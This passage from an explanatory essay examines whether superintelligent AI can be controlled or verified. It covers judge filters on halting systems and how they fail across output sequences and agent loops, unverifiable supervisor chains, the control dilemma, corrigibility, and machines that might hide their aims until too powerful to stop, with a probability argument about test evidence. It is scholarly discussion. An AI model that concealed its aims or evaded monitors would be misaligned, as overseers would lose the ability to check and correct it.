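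Another way to avoid the theorem is to restrict the design from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from a few parts and operations that engineers have proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to stop within a fixed number of steps. Engineers could then, in principle, check such a system on every input of a fixed size. In practice there are far too many inputs to check, about 10^30 for a length of only 100 bits.

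They therefore suggest a filter. A separate program, the judge, examines each output before it leaves the system, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge. But someone has to write a judge that recognizes harm, and a series of outputs may be harmful even if each is acceptable on its own. The guarantee can fail when engineers run a model in a loop as an agent, unless they limit the whole loop. Melo and colleagues stress that making a system stop lets people check whether it is safe but doesn't make it safe.

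A more capable AI system could do the checking, but it would also have to be checked. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any supervisor good enough to audit a general AI system is itself a general AI system. A chain of supervisors therefore always ends with one that nobody has certified.

### When "must" and "cannot" contradict each other

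The control dilemma can sound like a contradiction, but its two claims are consistent:

- If people build a superintelligence, they must control it fully to be safe.
- Nobody can fully control a superintelligence.

If people need full control of a superintelligence to be safe, and full control is impossible, then people who build one won't be safe, just as no one can safely cross a desert on foot if the crossing takes more water than a person can carry. A contradiction arises only if someone also claims that people will build the machine and be safe. People can avoid the contradiction by not building the machine, by showing that partial control is enough, or by giving the machine goals that make control unnecessary.

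They can also deny the second claim. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that to call safe superintelligence impossible is to make a claim about every possible design, which a single working design would refute. He said he would feel "very relaxed" about people's chances of eventually solving the problem if they had 200 years and no penalty for failing, but he worries that they will have neither that much time nor the chance to fail without penalty.

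Yampolskiy argues against building it, and SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) reports his call to halt AI development until people can be sure it is safe. Von Wendt and Ellen's summary is milder. It recommends considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and says the limits are no excuse for researchers to give up. Paul Christiano saw no strong evidence that the problem was impossible, but thought a proof of impossibility would at least make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

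Such an agreement would deprive people of the benefits of superintelligence, which Good thought they needed to survive, and a single developer could break it. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even a provably safe AI program wouldn't be enough, because someone could alter a copy or build an unsafe system independently. This is a problem for all three approaches, because controlling one machine, or making it share people's goals, doesn't stop anyone from building another without those safeguards.

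*Position* (2026) argues for control in addition to good goals. On this view, training shapes what a system does by default, while control determines whether people can overrule it when the default is wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues worked on a related property called corrigibility. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that a corrigible agent cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, even if it has reasons to resist. The paper compares this to a constitution, under which a more powerful body accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. The order "Disobey!" poses no problem for a corrigible machine, because it doesn't have to obey every order.

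Yampolskiy himself describes a balance in which people trade some of a system's capability for some control. He thinks such a system could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". The dilemma's first claim is false if limited risk is acceptable, and the balance he describes doesn't solve the problem if it isn't.

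Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter argue that a superintelligence should share human goals. They admit that controlling a far more intelligent machine may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but they argue that people can choose its goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a machine that wants only to help them. Stuart Russell expects companies to have strong commercial reasons to teach machines human values, because one household robot that cooked the family cat would ruin the industry. Tobias Baumann put the chance of success, in a narrow sense, at about 80 per cent after allowing for other people's views, but this figure is an opinion rather than a calculation.

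### A machine that might be hiding its aims

People who rely on shared goals have to know that the machine shares them. Nick Bostrom warned that a machine with other goals might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher asked what, if so, would count as evidence that a machine was safe.

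Danaher compares Bostrom's warning with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists say suffering is no evidence against a good God, because God may have reasons people can't understand. Critics answer that if God's reasons are so far beyond us, we can't be sure of much else, including whether God is deceiving us. Danaher sees a similar problem with AI, because if a machine may be hiding its aims whenever it behaves well, no amount of good behaviour shows that it is safe.

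Good behaviour is worthless as evidence of safety only if an unsafe machine can hide its aims perfectly. Suppose people think that a machine is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding its aims, and that a safe machine passes every test. If a machine hiding its aims would fail 1 per cent of tests at random, the probability that this machine is hiding them falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent after 100 passes, and to less than 1 per cent after 500. If it would never fail, the probability stays at 50 per cent after any number of passes. Bad behaviour would still be informative, just as Pérez-Acle's guard can confirm that a program is unsafe by watching it but can't always confirm that it is safe.

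Danaher thought this could count against people who warn about AI, because a fear that no observation could reduce may be absurd. But it could also be another reason to agree with them, because if nobody can ever gather evidence that a superintelligence is safe, building one means taking a risk that people can't measure.

It isn't absurd to suspect a machine of hiding its aims if it is capable of doing so. But a machine has to be good at deception before it can deceive perfectly, so tests of weaker machines can be informative. Researchers have evidence besides good behaviour under normal conditions, such as the experiment that changed o3's beliefs about the grader. They can also examine a model's internal workings, although *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that current methods extract individual features and don't explain decisions.

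None of this rules out a superintelligence that could fool every test, but it does give people a reason to find out at what level of ability their tests stop being informative, and to do so before they build anything above that level.
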